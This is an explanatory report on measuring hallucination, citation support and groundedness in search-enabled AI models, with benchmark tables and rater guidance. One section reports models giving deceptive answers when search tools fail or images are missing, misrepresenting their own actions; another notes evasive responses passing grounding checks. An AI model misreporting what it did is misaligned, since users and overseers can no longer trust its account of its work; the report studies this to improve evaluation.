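| Research papers | 84.0% | 29.6% | 75.3% | 52.6% |
| Medical guidelines | 85.6% | 29.2% | 74.0% | 48.8% |
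| Programming | 25.7% | 29.0% | 32.2% | 15.8% |
| Average | 60.0% | 30.2% | 53.8% | 38.2% |

The first three rows give shares of claims and the programming row gives a share of responses, so the average combines two units. Search made a large difference on research papers and medical guidelines. In two cases the rate rose by 2 or 3 points with search, but each figure is based on at most 1,500 claims or 600 responses, so these rises could be due to chance.

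The rates without search are high partly because the prompt required a source for every claim, so a model that couldn't look anything up had to recall titles, authors and contents from memory. The same model would probably have a lower rate if the user hadn't asked for sources.

On legal questions, reasoning before responding helped GPT-5.2 more than search did. Without search, its hallucination rate fell from 46.4% with no reasoning to 28.8% with a little and 25.7% with a lot, both below its 35.6% with search at the default reasoning setting. More reasoning didn't always help, though. GPT-5.2 did worse at the default, middle setting than at the low one, and Opus 4.5 had nearly the same rate at every setting.

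In the three subjects with citations, hallucination rates also rose as conversations went on, and 3% to 20% of the wrong references in a first response appeared again later. Fan and colleagues suggest that models build on their own earlier mistakes. In programming conversations the rates fell, probably because users usually start with a broad request and then ask about one function. A rater who judges the last turn should therefore check whether a citation first appeared in an earlier turn, and whether anything supported it there.

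### Real sources that don't support the claim

Search greatly reduced the number of bad references in HalluHard, but it less reliably got models to report their sources correctly. Fan and colleagues give separate rates for these two kinds of failure on the research questions. A claim can fail in both ways, so the table's figure for claims with a sound reference that didn't support them is the total minus the bad references.

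| Model | Bad reference | Sound reference, unsupported claim | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Thinking, no search | 28% | 47% | 75% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking, search | 6% | 46% | 53% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, no search | 39% | 45% | 84% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, search | 7% | 23% | 30% |

With search, GPT-5.2 cited far fewer papers that were wrong or didn't exist, but almost half of its claims still went beyond what a real paper said. Among claims with a sound reference, the unsupported share fell from 66% to 49% for GPT-5.2 and from 74% to 24% for Opus 4.5.

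Fan and colleagues suggest two reasons for the difference. Many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models couldn't open from a link, so a model might see only an abstract or a short extract. GPT-5.2 also cited research papers more often, while Opus 4.5 cited more encyclopedias, which are easier to open and summarise. If they are right, Opus 4.5's lower rate partly reflects a choice of easier sources. Those sources may be fine for a student who wants an overview, but they are less useful to a researcher who needs the original paper.

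One of the failed claims was that SimpleQA covers time-sensitive knowledge. The response cited the right paper, with the right details, but according to that paper, the questions were meant to have answers that would not change over time. Anyone who checked only that the paper existed would have passed the claim.

The grader also makes mistakes. Two postgraduate students checked more than 120 claims from ten responses, which took about ten hours because they first had to understand the papers. They agreed 92.5% of the time on whether the source supported the claim, and the grader matched their final labels 87.9% of the time. An older automated method, which reads only the extracts on a search results page, matched them 81.8% of the time. An extract may leave out a table or footnote that contains the evidence for a claim, so human raters should open the source as well.

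### Different models with the same search engine

Chatbots use different search engines, which makes it hard to tell whether a good answer came from the model or the engine. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by giving every model the same engine, Brave Search, with the same description of how to use it. Its search test has 1,884 questions, many of which take several steps to answer. For one question, the model must find the month of 2017 in which the European Medicines Agency gave a certain status to a drug. The drug is identified only by a database number, so the model first has to find its name.

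A separate test of 2,104 questions measures what models can recall without search. All the answers are in Wikipedia, and the researchers kept only questions that five open-weight models had got wrong. The table gives the December 2025 paper's results for four models. Wrong answers are those left after subtracting right answers and abstentions, so they may include a few that the grader couldn't classify.

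| Model | Memory test: right | Memory test: wrong | Search test: right | Search test: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76% | 22% | 84% | 12% |
| GPT-5 | 56% | 31% | 78% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 31% | 55% | 73% | 10% |
| GPT-5 mini | 16% | 16% | 68% | 10% |

The two tests use different questions, so GPT-5's rise from 56% to 78% doesn't measure the effect of search. The differences between models are more informative. The gap between the best and worst of these models was 60 percentage points from memory, but only 16 points with search. A small model that searches well can make up for much of the knowledge it lacks. GPT-5 mini scored far below Gemini 2.5 Pro's 63% on the memory test, but slightly above it on the search test, with 68% against 64%.

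Gemini 3 Pro had the most right answers but not the fewest wrong ones. It seldom abstained, while Opus 4.5 declined to answer 17% of the search questions and GPT-5 mini declined 22%. Models that searched more didn't always score higher. Gemini 3 Pro averaged 3.4 searches per question, compared with 4.3 for GPT-5 and 4.7 for Grok 4 Fast.

While building the part of their test that uses two-step questions from Wikipedia, Cheng and colleagues also tried those questions on the Gemini models of the time, which got 30% right without search and 38% with it. The gains from search on SimpleQA were several times larger. A two-step question might ask where Yoko Ono's spouse was born, without naming John Lennon, and a search engine is much less useful to a model that hasn't worked out what to look for.

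### Finding out where an answer went wrong

Suppose a user asks a chatbot with web search when Nora Tellwright joined Harrow Dye Works. The company history gives 1946, a local newspaper wrongly gives 1943, and her obituary gives no date. The table shows five ways the response could fail and, for each, what a rater would see in the search record, which lists the model's queries and the pages it opened.

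| What went wrong | Search record | Response |
|---|---|---|
| The model didn't search | No queries | "1943", with no source |
| It found nothing relevant | Queries, but only pages about other Tellwrights | "1943", with no source |
| It relied on a poor source | The newspaper article | "1943", citing the newspaper |
| It misread a good source | The company history, which says she applied in 1943 and joined in 1946 | "1943", citing the company history |
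| It cited a page that doesn't support the claim | The company history and the obituary | "1946", citing the obituary |

Four of these responses give the same wrong year, so a rater who only marks the answer as false will record four identical errors even though their causes differ. Developers need to know the causes because they require very different fixes. For example, training a model to read more carefully won't help if it answered without opening a page.

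The search record makes it fairly easy to find the cause of an error. The rater checks whether the model searched, whether any page it opened contained the answer, and whether the response matches that page. Many rating tasks show only the finished response, so the rater has to start from the citation. Suppose the response gives a date. If the cited page gives the same wrong date, the source is wrong. If the page gives the correct date and the response doesn't, the model misread it. If the page gives no date, the citation doesn't support the claim, though the date may still be right. An archived copy of the page from the date of the response is better evidence than the live page, which may have changed since the model read it.

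When there is no citation, the rater can't be sure whether the model searched. Running an obvious query may help. If "Harrow Dye Works history" immediately brings up the company history, the model either didn't search or used a poor query. But this is weaker evidence than a record of the model's searches, because search results vary by place and date.

An outdated page can be a poor source even if it was right when someone wrote it. A 2023 page that correctly names the head of an agency, for example, can't confirm who holds the job today. The rater should compare the page's date with the date the question asks about, and look for a newer page before accepting the answer.

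Models may fail to search because they are already confident of an answer. Fan and colleagues asked models short questions about obscure artworks and research papers, and about ones the researchers had invented. The models abstained more often on the invented items. The researchers suggest that models are more likely to guess about an obscure painting because, unlike an invented one, it has left some trace in the training data. Such traces might also stop a model from searching, although this experiment didn't test that. Raters should be especially suspicious of precise, uncited details about little-known people and works.

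Tamber, Bao and colleagues report in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* that models still often add unsupported information or contradict the text they are given, even when it is the right text. RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means writing a response from retrieved documents. Their company, Vectara, has tracked such errors since 2023.

Journalists found more sourcing problems than accuracy problems in AI assistants' answers about the news. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC had journalists from 22 public broadcasters assess about 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Serious sourcing problems, such as missing or misleading attributions, affected 31%, and major accuracy problems affected 20%, so at least 6% had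 both.

The 45% includes answers that lacked important context, confused opinion with fact, or gave accurate information with a misleading attribution, so it isn't a hallucination rate. The assistants were the consumer versions of mid-2025, and news is hard for them because the facts change quickly and old articles stay online. But the results fit those of HalluHard, where models with search often cited a real source for a claim the source didn't contain.

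### Better searching or better reading

A company with limited time has to choose which of these failures to work on first. Suppose a model finds an adequate source for 80% of questions. It gives a wrong answer 4% of the time when it has one and 40% of the time when it doesn't. (These numbers are invented.) Its overall error rate is

$$0.8 \times 0.04 + 0.2 \times 0.40 = 0.112$$

or 11.2%. Most of this comes from the 20% of questions without an adequate source, which produce 8 errors per 100 questions, compared with 3.2 from the rest. The table shows what three improvements would do.

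| Change | With an adequate source | Without one | Total error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.2% | 8.0% | 11.2% |
| Halve the misreading, from 4% to 2% | 1.6% | 8.0% | 9.6% |
| Find an adequate source 90% of the time | 3.6% | 4.0% | 7.6% |
| Abstain on half the questions it would get wrong without a source | 3.2% | 4.0% | 7.2% |

Better retrieval removes more than twice as many errors as better reading. Even a model that never misread a page would have an error rate of 8%, because retrieval sometimes misses the page it needs. Abstaining does slightly better than improving retrieval and may be cheaper, but it leaves 4 in every 100 questions unanswered.

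These conclusions depend on the error rates, and GPT-5.2's results on HalluHard's research questions support the opposite ones. With search, only 6% of its claims had a bad reference, while 46% had a sound reference that didn't support them. Halving the unsupported claims would lower its total error rate from 53% to about 30%. Correcting every bad reference would lower it only to about 49%, if claims with corrected references went unsupported as often as the others. A sound reference may still be an inadequate source, since a real paper may not contain the answer. Even so, a company should measure both rates on its own questions before deciding what to fix.

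For each question, raters need to record whether the retrieved pages contained the answer and, separately, whether the response was right. Ideally, they judge the pages before reading the response, so that a confident answer doesn't influence that judgment.

### When the retrieved text is incomplete

Retrieved text is often about the right subject but leaves out the fact the user needs. Suppose a user asks what year Tellwright joined Harrow, and the only page the model finds says it was "shortly after the war". A good response would repeat that and say that the page gives no year. If the model answers "1945", it has invented the year, even though the page makes it look reasonable.

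*Sufficient Context* (Joren et al., 2024) separated questions whose retrieved text contained enough information for an answer from those whose text didn't, and graded each response as correct, an abstention or a hallucination. Larger models such as Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 did very well when the text was sufficient, but when it wasn't, they often gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining. Smaller models often gave wrong answers or abstained even when the text was sufficient.

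So the best remedy depends on the model. A strong model of that generation mainly needed better retrieval or to abstain more often, while a weak one also needed to make better use of the context it was given. These models are now old, and newer ones may abstain more readily after a search, as Opus 4.5 did on the FACTS search test.

Retrieved text can help a model answer correctly even when it doesn't contain the full answer. For example, if the text states that Harrow hired nobody until the year after the war, the model can combine this with the war's end date, 1945, from its training data and infer that hiring began in 1946. Guidelines need to state whether raters should accept such an answer. If the prompt limits the model to the retrieved text, the answer fails. If the user only wants to know the year, the answer is correct, but the response should explain that the year is an inference.

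The labels in *Sufficient Context* need checking before reuse. One of the grading prompts in its appendix swaps the definitions of the two labels, so that "sufficient" means the documents are not sufficient to answer the question. A grader that followed them literally would reverse every verdict. The paper also counts an empty response as missing, along with "I don't know", although an empty response may come from a software fault and gives the user no information.

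### When search or an attachment fails

When a model tries to search and the tool fails, an honest response would say so, since a user who sees an ordinary answer will assume the search succeeded. Earlier models often made something up instead. To test for this, OpenAI gave models tasks that required tools such as a web browser, then disabled the tools or made them return error codes. It also gave them questions about images with the images removed.

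| Test | gpt-5-thinking | o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive responses, broken browsing tools | 11% | 61% |
| Deceptive responses, missing images | 9% | 87% |

OpenAI calls a response deceptive if it misrepresents the model's actions or internal reasoning. A response that describes a chart the model never received is deceptive by this definition, even if the description is correct.

The improvement came at least partly from training on the same kinds of problem. OpenAI had given gpt-5-thinking tasks with broken tools and missing images, and rewarded it for admitting that it couldn't finish them. The gain was much smaller on AbstentionBench, a broader test of questions that are unanswerable or lack necessary details. The model recognised 53% of the cases where it should have abstained, compared with 44% for o3. The gain on missing images also didn't reliably carry over to later models, since GPT-5.2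 Thinking often answered such questions anyway.

In September 2026, OpenAI reported a simpler test for GPT-6 Astra. The model receives a task that would normally need a search, but the search tool is unavailable, and the grader checks whether the final message says so. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol failed to disclose the missing tool ten times as often as Astra. On a slightly updated version of the test, GPT-5.6 Sol failed nearly 16 times as often as GPT-6 Sol, and GPT-5.6 Luna failed nearly three times as often as GPT-6 Luna.

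These ratios don't show how common the failures were. OpenAI also ran the test without the standard instructions its products use to discourage this behaviour, so ChatGPT users should see fewer failures than the test found.

A model could pass this test and still give a wrong answer. If the correct year is 1946, "I couldn't search, but I believe she joined in 1943" passes despite the error, while "1946" alone fails because it doesn't mention the failed search. Raters should therefore record accuracy separately from honesty about the search. They can judge honesty only if the task shows them that the tool failed, because a response written from memory may look exactly like one based on a search.

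### Grounded responses and true ones

Retrieval tests often measure only whether a response is grounded, which is easier to check than whether it is true. HalluHard might therefore pass a response that gives the false date, 1943, and cites the newspaper that printed it. It would count the correct date, 1946, as a hallucination if the response cited the obituary, which doesn't support that date.

Like Amazon's faithfulness measure, a test that measures only groundedness rewards evasive responses. The FACTS Grounding test (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard*, 2025) therefore requires a response to fulfil the user's request as well as be supported by the document.

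Human raters wrote the prompts for the test. Each prompt includes a document of up to 32,000 tokens, a request such as a summary or a question, and an instruction to use only that document. In the second version, described by Cheng and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 each check whether every claim in the response is grounded in the document, and the response fails if any claim is not. The same two models also reject any response that doesn't adequately answer the request.

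For example, a user attaches a company's annual report and asks for the main reasons that revenue fell in the third quarter. The model responds, "The company faced challenges in Q3 that impacted its revenue." The report fully supports this, but the graders reject the response because it gives no reasons. Human raters can apply the same rule by checking whether a response attempts the task before checking its claims, so they don't fact-check responses that would fail anyway.

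In December 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest grounding score, 74.2%, followed by Gemini 2.5 Flash with 69.9%, GPT-5 with 69.6% and Gemini 3 Pro with 69.0%. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 62.1%. Much of the shortfall from 100% may come from the graders, so even the best model may stray from the document or evade the request less than a quarter of the time.

Cheng and colleagues tested the graders on 320 responses that people had already labelled. The published percentages work out as follows.

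| Grader | Grounded responses wrongly failed | Ungrounded responses wrongly passed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 69 of 252 | 22 of 68 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 42 of 252 | 35 of 68 |

On average, the two graders passed 78% of the grounded responses and 42% of the ungrounded ones. If they made mistakes at the same rate on the leaderboard, a model whose responses were all grounded would score only about 78%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro would already be close to the maximum. The leaderboard responses may be easier or harder to grade than these 320, and the human labels may also contain errors. But the leaderboard's margins of error, which are 2 or 3 points for most models, don't include the graders' mistakes.

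Those mistakes also make models look more alike than they are. Without the check on whether a response answers the request, scores could range only from about 42% to 78%. A real difference of 20 percentage points between two models would therefore appear as about 7. The published gap between GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 is 7.5 points. Some of that gap may reflect the choice of graders, since GPT-5 is one of them.
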